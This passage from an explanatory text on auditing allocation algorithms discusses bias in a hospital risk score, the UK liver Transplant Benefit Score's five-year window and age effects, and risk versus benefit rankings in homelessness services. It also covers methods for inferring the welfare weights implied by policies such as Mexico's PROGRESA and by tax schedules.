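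The 46.5% figure measures the gap in illness at equal scores, counted in places. An auditor should not read it as a forecast of what a better target would achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance. It also only replaced white patients with Black ones, so a sick white patient below the cut-off stayed there. The 26.7% figure is closer to what a hospital could obtain. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected only a small part of the gap.

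The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted spending, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial on past data, and the paper describes adding an improved version to the product as a goal for a later round of development. The researchers also offered other developers free help with removing bias from health algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, which is published by the foundation that funded the study.

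The better measure in step 4 is also flawed. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so people who seldom see a doctor may look healthier than they are, and the true gap may be larger. Enrolment can also distort the comparison, because an effective programme makes its patients healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

Health systems want to find the patients who will benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. The study shows that spending is a poor measure of need, but it doesn't test that assumption, so even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients who would benefit most.

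### Five years of life after a transplant

The UK's scheme for allocating livers measures benefit directly. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes its purpose as increasing the years of life gained from transplanted livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list. Before the scheme began in 2018, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, each liver went to a transplant centre in the donor's region, and the centre chose a patient by estimated need. Most livers from donors who die by brain death now go to whichever compatible patient has the highest Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as

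predicted five-year survival with this liver − predicted five-year survival on the waiting list

The calculation uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor. At the end of March 2025, 781 people were on the list. About 70% of those who join the non-urgent list for a liver alone receive one within two years.

The aim is to gain years of life, but the training target counts only those gained within the next five years. The two differ most for people who could expect to live long after a transplant, most of whom are young. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three more years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one more year without and 12 with. If we read five-year survival as the years a person lives within that window, the score counts a gain of two years for the younger patient and four for the older. Over their whole lives, the younger patient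 would gain 37 years and the older 11.

Seven patient organisations made this objection in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), their joint response to an official review of the scheme. PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a liver disease often diagnosed in fairly young adults. The organisations attribute the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and argue that the data now exist to predict further ahead. If that is right, the scheme includes a moral position because longer-term data were missing.

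The response also quotes Attia, Webb and colleagues, who modelled the effect of age on the score in 2024. They found that predicted benefit rises with age, so much that some older patients who are not ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for the list would outrank many younger patients with severe disease. Predicted benefit is the difference between two predictions, so it rises with age whenever age lowers predicted survival on the list by more than it lowers predicted survival after a transplant. The five-year limit makes this more likely, because an older recipient's death in year eight does not lower the score.

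Lengthening the window would help younger patients, but that would also be a moral choice. A planner who counts every future year gives the young a large advantage because they have more years to gain. Some people would defend this by arguing that someone who dies at 33 has had a worse life, taken as a whole, than someone who dies at 66. Others think a person's claim to be saved should not be weaker because they have fewer years left. The five-year window is closer to the second view, since it treats everyone who would survive the five years as doing equally well.

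Officials have partly defended the scheme and partly conceded the criticism. Fewer people die while waiting, as the scheme promised, and PSC Support and the other charities accept this. Livers moved from younger to older patients, and death rates became more even across the age range, which the scheme's defenders can fairly cite in its favour.

The review committee largely sided with the critics on age. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* response of September 2025, the committee's draft report linked the long waits of PSC patients to the weight on age, and recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a tool for calculating scores, a way for patients to appeal, and a needs-based score that includes quality of life. Critics had also complained that quality of life was left out. The current score counts only survival, so years of exhaustion or constant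 itching on the waiting list add nothing to a patient's priority.

In the winter of 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its work and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the critical study of age. Patients may be less reassured by the scheme's record of carrying out changes, since PSC Support complains that some adjustments have still not been made more than five years after officials agreed to them.

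### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

In 2018 the UK moved from allocating livers by need to allocating them by benefit, and it may now partly reverse that change. A *risk ranking* orders people by how badly they would fare without the service. A *benefit ranking* orders them by how much the service would improve their prospects. The liver score contains both, because predicted survival on the waiting list measures risk. Allen and colleagues simulated allocation by risk, by survival after the transplant, and by the difference between the two. In an example with three invented patients, each rule can choose a different patient. The figures are years of life within the five-year window.

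| Patient | On the list | After a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Dan | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Eve | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Cara is at the greatest risk, Eve would live longest after a transplant, and Dan would gain the most.

The rankings agree completely when people who would fare worse without the service always gain more from it. A simple case shows when to expect this. Suppose someone who would reach level r without the service would reach a + c × r with it. Then

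benefit = a − (1 − c) × r

If c is below 1, the service narrows the differences between people and benefit falls as r rises, so ranking people by benefit gives the same order as ranking them by risk. If c is above 1, the service widens the differences and the benefit ranking reverses the risk ranking. A selective course might do this if it helps most the students who were already doing well. If c is exactly 1, everyone gains equally and benefit gives no reason to prefer anyone. The relationship is rarely linear in real services, but an auditor can still usefully ask whether a service tends to narrow or widen differences.

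The liver score counts survival only up to five years, which artificially narrows the differences between patients in predicted survival after a transplant. If most recipients live through all five years, their predicted survival is close to five years, and ranking patients by benefit is close to ranking them by their risk of dying without a transplant. The score may therefore depart less from need than its name suggests.

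Different rankings can select the same people, as several did with the six applicants. When they select different people, the difference in benefit can be large. The rule for job seekers that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe is a risk ranking. Suppose counselling lowers the probability of long-term unemployment from 90% to 88% for one kind of job seeker and from 50% to 30% for another. Giving 100 places to the first kind prevents two cases, compared with 20 for the second. The risk ranking gives every place to the first kind, yet it looks successful when judged by its predictions, because 90 of the 100 people it selects would have become long-term unemployed without help.

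A utilitarian would use the benefit ranking, as long as a unit of the target is worth the same to everyone. The risk ranking fits the worst-off-first rule. Leximin and the kinds of prioritarianism that depend on gains require two predictions for each person, one with the service and one without. If a model makes only one prediction per person, its designers either have not followed these theories or have assumed that benefit rises with risk. The auditor can ask them for evidence for that assumption.

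Ranking by risk also has a practical advantage, because an agency can check a prediction of risk against what happens to the people it does not serve. The agency can never observe how much the service benefits any one person, since nobody both receives it and goes without it. It has to estimate benefit from trials or comparisons between similar people.

### Vulnerability scores and housing

Homelessness services in the United States and Canada have relied heavily on predicted risk. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) covers 57 papers, nearly all from those two countries. About 53% of the models predicted risk and 26% allocated resources, and only nine papers examined fairness or bias. Moon and Guha criticize the risk models for focusing mainly on who should receive services and not fully accounting for what each person needs. They also criticize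 the allocation models for relying on unrealistic assumptions and simulated data.

The most widely used assessment for homeless young people in the US gives each person a vulnerability score from 0 to 17, and many communities follow its recommendations. A score of 8 or more qualifies someone for permanent supportive housing, a score from 4 to 7 leads to a short-term rent subsidy, and anyone below 4 gets only basic services. Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, point out that these cut-offs were not based on the effect of the housing. Someone with a high score might need permanent housing most, but that doesn't mean this kind of housing would work best for them. By December 2020, OrgCode, one of the organisations that developed the assessment, was calling for new approaches.

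Rahmattalabi and colleagues propose an alternative that starts by estimating benefit. They use past records to divide people into groups whose members would gain about as much as one another from any given type of housing, and treat each group as a queue. An optimisation then determines which types of housing each queue can receive. Within those limits, housing goes to whoever has waited longest. The optimisation maximises the average rate of stable exit from homelessness, with constraints that keep waiting times to a minimum and set a floor for each demographic group.

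A simulation in the paper shows how a vulnerability cut-off can misallocate housing. The researchers set the effects of housing themselves, so they knew which kind worked best for whom. Permanent housing worked for 60% of people with the highest scores and 60% of those with the lowest, while short-term help worked for only 20% of either group. In part of the middle range, these rates were reversed. A rule that reserves permanent housing for the highest scores would therefore fail the people with the lowest scores, who need it just as much to leave homelessness. Dividing people into more queues raised the success rate by about a quarter compared with a single queue.

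Using real records of homeless young people, the researchers estimate that their policy would keep waits as short as a single line would, and that the rate of exit from homelessness would be 7% higher for Black people and 15% higher for those under 17. No agency had tried the policy, and the estimates assume, perhaps wrongly, that the records contain everything that influenced both who received housing and how they fared. If caseworkers gave permanent housing to the young people who seemed hardest to help, but didn't record why they seemed so, the records would make that housing look less effective than it is.

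Ranking people by predicted benefit can also reproduce past unfairness, much as using spending did in the hospital study. Rahmattalabi and colleagues cite evidence that permanent supportive housing produces worse outcomes for Black clients in Los Angeles. If this is because the service treats them worse, ranking by benefit alone would move them down the list, even though their risk scores would not change.

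The floor for each group is meant to limit this, and the paper attributes the idea to Rawls. But the formula applies the floor to each group's average gain over basic services, apart from a constant shared by all groups. Suppose housing raises one group's rate of stable exit from 20% to 30% and another's from 60% to 70%. Both groups gain ten points, so the formula treats them as equally well served. Under the difference principle, the first group would have priority because it is still far behind.

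The four steps also apply to a benefit model, since it has a target variable. This model's target is 1 for a stable exit to a family home or supportive housing, and 0 for leaving the records because of imprisonment or death. Training on this outcome therefore gives a policy as much credit for keeping someone out of prison as for keeping someone alive.

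## Inferring whom a policy favours from its decisions

A policy may put one household ahead of another because that household would benefit more, or because the policy gives its benefit more weight. The objective function and target variable often don't show which reason applies, especially when a model predicts risk or poverty and nobody has estimated benefit. If an auditor can estimate benefit separately, they can use the policy's decisions as evidence about its welfare weights. Rosenfeld and Xu describe this as an inverse task, in which the analyst starts from a policy and looks for the welfare function it maximises, instead of choosing a welfare function and looking for the best policy.

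In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for inferring whom a policy favours from how it ranks people, and applied it to a large cash transfer programme in Mexico.

### Weights from a single list

Suppose a policy selects A, B and C from the six applicants, and the auditor assumes that it maximises a weighted sum of gains. D would gain three times as much as A, so A's weight must be at least three times D's. For any pair of selected and rejected applicants, dividing the rejected applicant's gain by the selected applicant's gives the minimum ratio of the selected applicant's weight to the rejected applicant's.

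| Selected applicant | Weight relative to D | Weight relative to E | Weight relative to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gain 2) | at least 3 | at least 1.5 | at least 0.5 |
| B (gain 5) | at least 1.2 | at least 0.6 | at least 0.2 |
| C (gain 4) | at least 1.5 | at least 0.75 | at least 0.25 |

Bounds of 1 or less are not evidence of favouritism, because equal weights would satisfy them. The other four are evidence, but they are only minimums, so A's weight might be 3 times D's or 300 times. The auditor could learn more if the policy ranked all the applicants, from A down to F. Comparing A with B would then show that A's weight must be at least 2.5 times B's.

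All of this depends on the estimates of benefit. If A's gain were really 6, the bound relative to D would fall to 1, and choosing A over D would not suggest that the policy favoured A.

Another difficulty, familiar from Hu and Chen's result, is that separate weights for every person can explain any list. To learn something general, the auditor has to assume that weights depend only on a few traits, such as income or family size. Even then, one pattern of decisions can have several explanations. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a rule that puts poor households first. If everyone benefits equally, the rule implies higher weights for the poor. If the poor benefit more, it may imply equal weights, and if they benefit much more, it may imply higher weights for the rich, because equal weights would have put the poor further ahead than the rule does.

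### From a ranking to weights

The six applicants had one kind of gain, but a real programme can affect several outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues write the value of serving a household as

value = w(x) × (b₁ × effect on outcome 1 + b₂ × effect on outcome 2 + … + a)

Here w(x) is the welfare weight of a household with traits x. The *outcome weights* b₁, b₂ and so on measure how much the policy values each kind of effect, such as better health or higher consumption. The constant a is the value of serving a household regardless of the measured outcomes, and it can greatly change the inferred welfare weights. If getting a place counted for 2 units, serving A would be worth 4 before weighting and serving D would be worth 8, so A's weight would need to be only twice D's.

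The first step is to estimate how the programme affects different kinds of household. A randomised trial makes this easiest, because the analyst can compare households that received the programme with similar ones that did not. If large families in the programme consume 20% more than large families outside it, and small families 10% more than their counterparts, the analyst predicts gains of 20% and 10% respectively. Björkegren and colleagues use a regression that does this for many household traits at once.

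The second step is to find the weights that best explain the ranking. Strict inequalities would be too demanding, since officials make mistakes and the estimated effects contain errors. The researchers therefore treat the ranking as if someone had filled it from the top, choosing each time from the households still left, with a higher chance for households of higher value. The probability that household i comes next is

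exp(value of i) / sum of exp(value) over i and everyone ranked below i

If only A and D are ranked and both have a weight of 1, the probability that A comes first is about 2%. It rises to 50% if A's weight is 3, and to 88% if A's weight is 4. The researchers multiply these probabilities for every place in the ranking, then search for the welfare weights and outcome weights that make the product as large as possible. Economists call this model an exploded logit.

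To keep the search manageable, they assume that each trait multiplies a household's welfare weight by a fixed factor, and they report the logarithm of that factor. A figure of 0.1 for household size would mean that each extra member raises the weight by about 10%. The policy favours traits with positive figures and disfavours those with negative ones. They repeat both steps many times with randomly reweighted data, so that the margins of error include uncertainty about the effects as well as the weights.

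### The exclusion restriction

The method works only if some traits predict benefit but do not affect the welfare weights, an assumption economists call an *exclusion restriction*. Without it, predicted benefit and the weights depend on exactly the same traits. Any priority that seems to follow benefit could then come from a weight on those traits, and the auditor could set every outcome weight to zero and still explain the ranking equally well.

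Suppose two households have the same income and size, and their heads have the same age, education and ethnicity, but one includes more women in their twenties. In the trial, transfers raised consumption more in households with more such women. The auditor assumes that the two households have the same welfare weight, so if the policy consistently ranks households with more of these women higher, the auditor can infer that it values gains in consumption. Once the auditor knows how much the policy values these gains, comparing households that benefit equally but differ in income shows how much weight it gives to income.

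For the Mexican programme, Björkegren and colleagues excluded detailed measures of household composition, such as the number of men aged 55 or over and the number of women aged 20 to 34. They argue that the mix of men and women in a home is unlikely to change how much a policy values a child's welfare. This is plausible, but the ranking cannot confirm it.

*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2013) draws a similar distinction between traits that affect people's utility and traits that affect how much society values helping them. Family background may make someone seem more deserving without changing how much they benefit from an extra dollar. A taste for leisure changes how much a person dislikes working, though society may see no reason to compensate them for it. An exclusion restriction needs traits like the taste for leisure, which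 affect how much a person benefits but not how much society values helping them.

An auditor who cannot defend excluding any trait can still fix some of the values and estimate the rest. The auditor could assume equal welfare weights and work out which outcomes the policy would have to value, or take the value of health from medical research and work out the welfare weights. Either result is conditional on the values that were fixed. It might show, for example, that a policy that valued only health would have to favour large families to produce the observed ranking.

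### What PROGRESA's ranking implies

In 1997 the Mexican government launched PROGRESA, which paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (then about $20) if they visited a doctor regularly or kept their children in school. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score. They first classified households as poor or not poor by income per head, then used discriminant analysis to approximate that classification from traits such as household structure, language, occupation and housing materials. Village meetings reviewed the list and changed a few cases. CDEP's *What Do Policies Value?* (2023), a project page from a Columbia University research centre, describes this targeting as algorithmic. It is a simple example of a learned allocation policy whose target variable was poverty rather than how much a household would benefit.

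The government also ran a trial in 506 villages. It chose 320 at random to join in the summer of 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used surveys from the trial to study 7,767 ranked households, each with at least one child aged five or under and at least one aged 6 to 16. They estimated effects from the 6,784 households that were potentially eligible and used those estimates to predict effects for the rest.

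The analysis covered the three outcomes that the programme's documents emphasised: consumption per person, illness among young children and missed days of school. On average, the transfers raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days by 0.165 per young child, with almost no effect on missed school. The effects varied widely between households. In particular, consumption rose much more in indigenous households than in others.

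The table gives each trait's contribution to the 1999 ranking, then the welfare weights that remain once the researchers account for benefit. The last two columns cover a revised poverty score from 2003 and a survey of Mexican residents.

| Trait of household | Priority in 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
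| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each extra member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

PROGRESA ranked indigenous households 0.606 log points higher than otherwise similar households, which multiplies their priority by about 1.8, but it gave less weight to their benefits. The implied weight is −0.174 (95% confidence interval −0.225 to −0.042), so a unit of benefit to an indigenous household counted for about 16% less than a unit to a comparable household. Under equal weights, indigenous households' larger gains would have justified ranking them even higher. Someone who saw only the ranking could miss this and reasonably conclude that the programme favoured them.

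The size of this correction is better supported than the negative sign. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the implied weight became positive, though still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive when they used only the yes-or-no eligibility decision. When they dropped the exclusion restriction and assumed that the policy valued a single outcome at a fixed rate, the weight was again positive, and in most cases smaller than the ranking would imply. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), a summary by the same three researchers, reports no implicit favouritism towards indigenous households and some evidence that the policy slightly disfavoured them.

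The welfare weights inferred from a policy's decisions depend heavily on how much weight the policy gives to consumption. Suppose a transfer raises the logarithm of consumption by 0.1 in one household and by 0.3 in another. Björkegren and colleagues estimate an outcome weight of 6.07 for log consumption, relative to a base value of 1 for providing the transfer. Serving the second household is then worth about 1.8 times as much as serving the first, before any welfare weight is applied. With an outcome weight of 1, the ratio would be only about 1.2. The rank of an indigenous household that gains a lot may therefore imply a low welfare weight in the first case but not in the second.

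An auditor who reported only the implied weight of −0.190 on income would understate how far the fitted welfare function favours the poor. The function measures consumption in logarithms, so even without that weight, an extra 100 pesos counts for nearly twice as much for someone living on 200 pesos as for someone living on 400.

### Deference to households

Most of what a cash transfer achieves depends on how families spend it, and this changes what the outcome weights mean. A family that spends sensibly by its own standards divides its money so that the last peso spent on each use is worth about the same to it. A planner who trusts the family's judgement has no reason to care whether it spends an extra peso on food or shoes. This planner would value the transfer itself, through the constant a, but would give no extra priority to families whose food consumption rises most.

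For outcomes that households choose, an outcome weight therefore measures the difference between the policy's valuation and the household's own. A policy that fully deferred to households would have weights of zero on these outcomes. The estimated weight on consumption is 6.07 (interval 4.04 to 7.19), which implies that the policy valued consumption more than the families did. In their VoxDev summary, the researchers suggest that designers might have worried that parents were spending too little on their children, and so directed money to households that would spend more of it straight away.

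Formal tests reject equal welfare weights for all households (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻³¹) and deference to households (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³). But the tests assume that the exclusion restriction holds and that the researchers chose the right outcomes, and the p-values don't measure whether those assumptions are true.

By the same estimates, about 55% of the value of the average transfer came from simply providing it and about 45% from its effect on consumption, leaving less than 1% for health and schooling, even though the programme's documents emphasised the health and education of poor children. The audit covers only how PROGRESA ranked households. It leaves out the conditions attached to the money, which officials also used to promote schooling and health. Officials may therefore have cared a great deal about schooling and still seen no reason to promote it through the ranking.

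### The 2003 score and the views of residents

In 2003 the government expanded the programme and changed the score to give higher priority to older and smaller households. The implied weight for indigenous households became slightly positive, while the extra weight for low income shrank by more than half. Officials may have intended neither change. If estimates of benefit exist, an auditor can run the same calculation on a proposed score, so the government could have learned of both changes before adopting the new score.

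To compare the implied values with stated ones, Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 using *multiple price lists*, series of choices between two options whose terms change step by step. A respondent might choose between helping one kind of household and giving another kind an amount that rises with each choice. The point at which the respondent switches shows how much more the first household counts. The researchers used the median answer to limit the influence of a few extreme respondents.

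Residents broadly agreed with the direction of the 1999 weights on income, family size and education, but they put much less weight on education, and their estimated weights on income and family size were not clearly different from zero. Unlike the policy, they gave indigenous households a positive weight. They also valued children's health more than the policy did, and more than they expected parents to. Other answers showed support for paternalism. These findings don't settle which of these standards an auditor should apply to a policy.

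### Policies that other values would produce

The researchers can also run the calculation forwards, using a set of weights and the estimated effects to rank the households again and predict what would have happened if the programme had served the same number of households in that order. In the table, the last three policies keep the welfare weights from 1999 but value only one outcome.

| Values behind the ranking | Priority for indigenous households | Priority for higher income | Log consumption per person | Missed school days per child | Sick days per young child |
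|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 score | 0.606 | −0.237 | 4.803 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' stated values | 2.289 | −0.344 | 4.817 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | 1.987 | −0.183 | 4.819 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only consumption | 2.372 | −0.375 | 4.819 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling | −0.114 | 0.303 | 4.798 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health | −0.023 | 0.178 | 4.794 | 0.172 | 0.600 |

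A planner who cared only about schooling would give priority to richer and smaller households, and would reduce missed days by about 14%. Few people would guess these priorities from the aim alone, because they depend on which households' attendance the transfers changed.

Equal welfare weights would more than triple the priority of indigenous households but raise average consumption by less than 2%, so average consumption is a poor guide to who receives the money. The policy based on residents' values would also produce average outcomes close to those of the actual programme, and Björkegren and colleagues describe the two policies as close. But it would give indigenous households nearly four times as much priority in log points, which is a large difference for an indigenous family near the cut-off.

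### Need that the data do not record

An inferred weight can be wrong because officials responded to something the auditor cannot see. Björkegren and colleagues describe a policymaker who wants to help the neediest households and does not care how they spend the money. If needy households happen to spend more of a grant on food, and the auditor leaves the signs of need out of the welfare weights, the ranking will wrongly appear to come from a policymaker who weights everyone equally and values food consumption.

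This worry applies to PROGRESA, because officials built the score to identify poor households and used household structure to do it. If a certain mix of adults was a sign of poverty that the income figures missed, the score would have ranked those households higher because they were poor. Under the exclusion restriction, however, their higher ranking can only reflect their larger gains in consumption. The estimated outcome weight on consumption would then be too high, which would make the implied weight for indigenous households too low. The headline result could therefore be partly due to the exclusion restriction, which was needed to estimate it.

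An auditor can address this by letting more of the traits that might signal need enter the welfare weights, but each one added leaves one fewer to exclude, and eventually none are left. Björkegren and colleagues tried several sets of traits for PROGRESA and found that almost all their results stayed qualitatively the same, though this doesn't show that the results would hold for other sets.

Leaving out a trait can also hide discrimination. If a policy is biased by race and the auditor lets the weights depend only on income, the bias may show up as a preference for the income level common in the favoured group. The researchers therefore recommend including traits that might be a source of bias as well as those a policy has good reason to consider.

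Unmeasured outcomes cause a similar problem, because the method assumes that the programme did not affect them or that the policy did not value them. Earlier research found that PROGRESA households invested part of their transfers, which may have raised their later living standards but reduced their consumption at the time. Some also shared money with neighbours outside the programme. If certain kinds of household shared more than others, serving them would do more good than estimated. The trial was not designed to detect such differences.

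### Wrong beliefs about benefit

The implied weights are calculated from the policy's decisions and the best available estimates of benefit, which may differ from what the designers believed. PROGRESA's officials had to rank households before the trial could produce results, so they could not have learned from the trial that indigenous households would gain more. If they believed that every household would benefit equally, the ranking itself gives the welfare weights, and the weight for indigenous households is 0.606. With the measured benefits, it is −0.174. An auditor could therefore conclude that the same decisions favour indigenous households or disfavour them, depending on whose beliefs about benefit the auditor uses.

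Economists had already met this problem in research on taxation. In what they call the *inverse-optimum* approach, they assume that a government has chosen the best tax schedule by its own standards, and work out the welfare weights that would make this true. A higher tax rate on high incomes raises money from the people who earn them, but it also gives them less reason to earn. If a government keeps the rate low even though higher taxes would discourage little work, it must place considerable value on money in the hands of high earners. Rearranging a standard formula that Saez and Stantcheva use gives

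g = 1 − α × e × t / (1 − t)

Here g is the average welfare weight of people above some income, scaled so that the population average is 1, and t is the tax rate on an extra dollar at that income. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's taxable income responds when they keep more of each extra dollar. The number α describes the shape of the income distribution and is unrelated to the α of alpha-fairness.

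For a top tax rate of 42.5% and an α of 1.5, the inferred g depends on e, which is how strongly people are assumed to respond to the tax. If e is 0.25, g is 0.72, so a dollar to a high earner is worth nearly three quarters as much as a dollar spread over everyone. If e is 0.9, g is almost exactly zero, and if e is 1.2, g is −0.33.

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, applied this approach to France. When they assumed that people's willingness to work responds weakly to taxes, the implied weights were positive and fell with income, as most theories predict. When they assumed a stronger but still plausible response, the weights on the richest taxpayers became negative. Taken literally, negative weights mean the French state would have considered it an improvement to make these taxpayers worse off even if nobody else gained. Bourguignon and Spadaro note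 that very odd implied preferences may instead mean that the assumptions about labour supply or people's abilities are wrong.

The American results are puzzling in the opposite direction. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, assumed an elasticity of 0.3 and found weights above 0.6 for the top 1% of earners in 1990, 2000 and 2010. If welfare rose with the logarithm of consumption, a dollar to the average household in that group would count for about 4% as much as a dollar to a median family. Either tax policy did not reflect the public's values, or people believed that taxes discourage work far more than research finds, or the public gave the rich much more weight than economists usually assume. Surveys in which most Americans want high earners to pay more support the first explanation. But Lockwood and Weinzierl found that such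 answers may change with the information respondents receive, and they did not determine which explanation was right.

They also found that the implied weight on top earners jumped after the tax reform of 1986, which cut the top rate from 50% to 28%. It seems at least as likely that Congress fixed a badly designed tax code as that the country's moral views changed so quickly. An auditor who sees implied weights change after a software update should likewise be slow to conclude that anyone's values have changed.

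Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, interprets the weights as the trade-offs that the tax system makes available, regardless of what anyone thinks of rich and poor people. Using US tax returns from 2012, Hendren estimated weights of about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution and 0.65 at the top. Each weight is also the government's cost of giving someone a dollar through the tax system. That cost is about $1.15 for low earners, because some of them adjust their earnings to collect more credits, and about $0.65 for high earners.

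Björkegren and colleagues extended the inverse-optimum approach from taxes that depend on income alone to policies that consider many traits and affect many outcomes. They accept that the implied preferences may differ from a policymaker's own if the policymaker had different beliefs about the programme's effects, and see this as a reason to show policymakers the results so they can correct the policy. This is a sensible use of the method, but an auditor who wants to assign blame should also find out what the designers believed about benefit at the time and calculate the weights from those beliefs too.

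### Noisy estimates

An auditor rarely knows benefits precisely. Suppose A's gain from a place could be anything from 1 to 3. A's weight relative to D's must be at least 6 if the gain is 1, but at least 2 if it is 3. Random errors in the benefit estimates also tend to hide any connection between benefit and rank. A policy that responds to benefit may then appear to ignore it, and the auditor may mistake this response for favouritism towards the people who happen to gain most.

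More flexible statistical methods do not necessarily help. Causal forests, a machine learning method for estimating how effects vary between people, can detect patterns that a simple regression would miss, but their individual predictions are often noisier. For PROGRESA, Björkegren and colleagues obtained similar results with both methods, and again after correcting for measurement error. In their simulations, once the sample for estimating benefit was large enough, observing more ranked households made the weights considerably more precise. This helps auditors because rankings are cheaper to collect than experimental results.

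If everyone benefits equally, an auditor cannot separate the value a policy places on an outcome from the weight it places on a person, however large the sample. If the people whose health improves most are always those whose consumption rises most, the auditor may still recover the welfare weights but cannot tell which of the two outcomes the policy values. Yes-or-no decisions can be used, but they provide less information than a full ranking. Other researchers estimate only a single number from past decisions, such as the parameter p of a power mean, which requires less information from the data.

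The PROGRESA estimates have changed over time. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), an earlier draft of the study, used causal forests and 6,642 households, and estimated the weight for indigenous households at 11.7% below that for others. According to the draft's abstract, the programme assigned indigenous households a lower weight; according to the 2025 abstract, it only did not assign them a higher one. Residents' answers changed more. In the draft's 2021 survey of 315 people, the stated weight for indigenous households was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a larger survey two years later gave a clearly positive figure. The finding that the policy and the public disagree about indigenous households depends on that second survey.

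## Fitting a welfare function to past decisions, and the limits of doing so

The PROGRESA study estimated how much each kind of household counted, but it assumed that the policy added up weighted benefits. An auditor may want to recover the whole welfare function, including how much total welfare the decision-maker would give up to help the worst off. In a power mean, this trade-off depends on the parameter p. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study how many past decisions someone would need to learn such a function. One of their examples is the many decisions American health officials made during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as closing schools, which helped medically vulnerable people but harmed students and parents. If the officials were trying to maximise some welfare function, their decisions should contain evidence about which one.

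### Learning p from scores or comparisons

Pardeshi and colleagues use a power mean in which each person also has a fixed weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

W = (w₁ × u₁^p + … + wₙ × uₙ^p)^(1/p)

They assume that the learner knows how well off each option would leave everyone. The decision-maker then either gives each option a welfare score or only indicates which of two options is better. Scores are much more informative. Suppose an option would leave Ana at 9 and Ben at 1, and both have equal weight. If an official scores it at 3, then p must be 0, because 3 is the geometric mean of 9 and 1. If the official instead prefers an option that leaves both at 4, we learn only that p is below 0.5. Past decisions usually provide comparisons, since officials rarely put a number on the welfare of a whole community.

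When the weights are known, the number of scored examples needed to learn the function does not grow with the number of people affected, because an exact score fits only one value of p unless everyone is equally well off. For a given set of unequal welfare levels, the power mean always rises with p.

Comparisons are harder to learn from, because the preferred option can change several times as p rises. With n people and equal weights, it can change up to n − 1 times, and it changes five times in one of the paper's six-person examples. Suppose an auditor has five comparisons, each involving six people. There are 32 possible patterns of answers, but each answer can change at most five times as p rises, so there are at most 25 changes in total and 26 patterns that a power mean with equal weights can produce. If the auditor sees any other pattern, no such power mean fits. Learning is possible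 because the family cannot fit every pattern. More people allow more changes, but the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

If the weights are unknown, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n log n for both scores and comparisons, because the learner has to estimate a weight for each person as well as p. This is a serious obstacle for a programme with thousands of applicants, and another reason to make the weights depend on a few traits, as the PROGRESA study did.

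Decision-makers also make mistakes. If each comparison is wrong with a fixed probability ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². That means four times as many comparisons if a quarter of them are wrong, and 25 times as many if two fifths are. Pardeshi and colleagues also consider a more realistic model, in which mistakes are more likely when two options are almost equally good:

probability of preferring option 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (log W₁ − log W₂)))

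Here τ measures how reliably the decision-maker chooses the option with more welfare. If one of two options has 10% more welfare, an official with a τ of 10 would choose it about 72% of the time, while one with a τ of 1 would choose it about 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

To find p, the researchers try 71 values, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1. For each value, they gradually adjust the weights to reduce the error. They then keep the p that fits best. A gradual search for p itself could get stuck, because the fit may get worse before it gets better.

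Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from an American non-profit that sends donated food to local organisations. Earlier researchers had modelled how much each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and staff, would value sending a donation to each organisation. Pardeshi and colleagues used these utilities but simulated the decision-maker. They picked a p and a set of weights, calculated the welfare of each option, and added noise. With more data and less noise, the estimates came closer to the values they had picked. The test shows that the method can recover a power mean if one produced the decisions, but not that the non-profit or any real official uses one.

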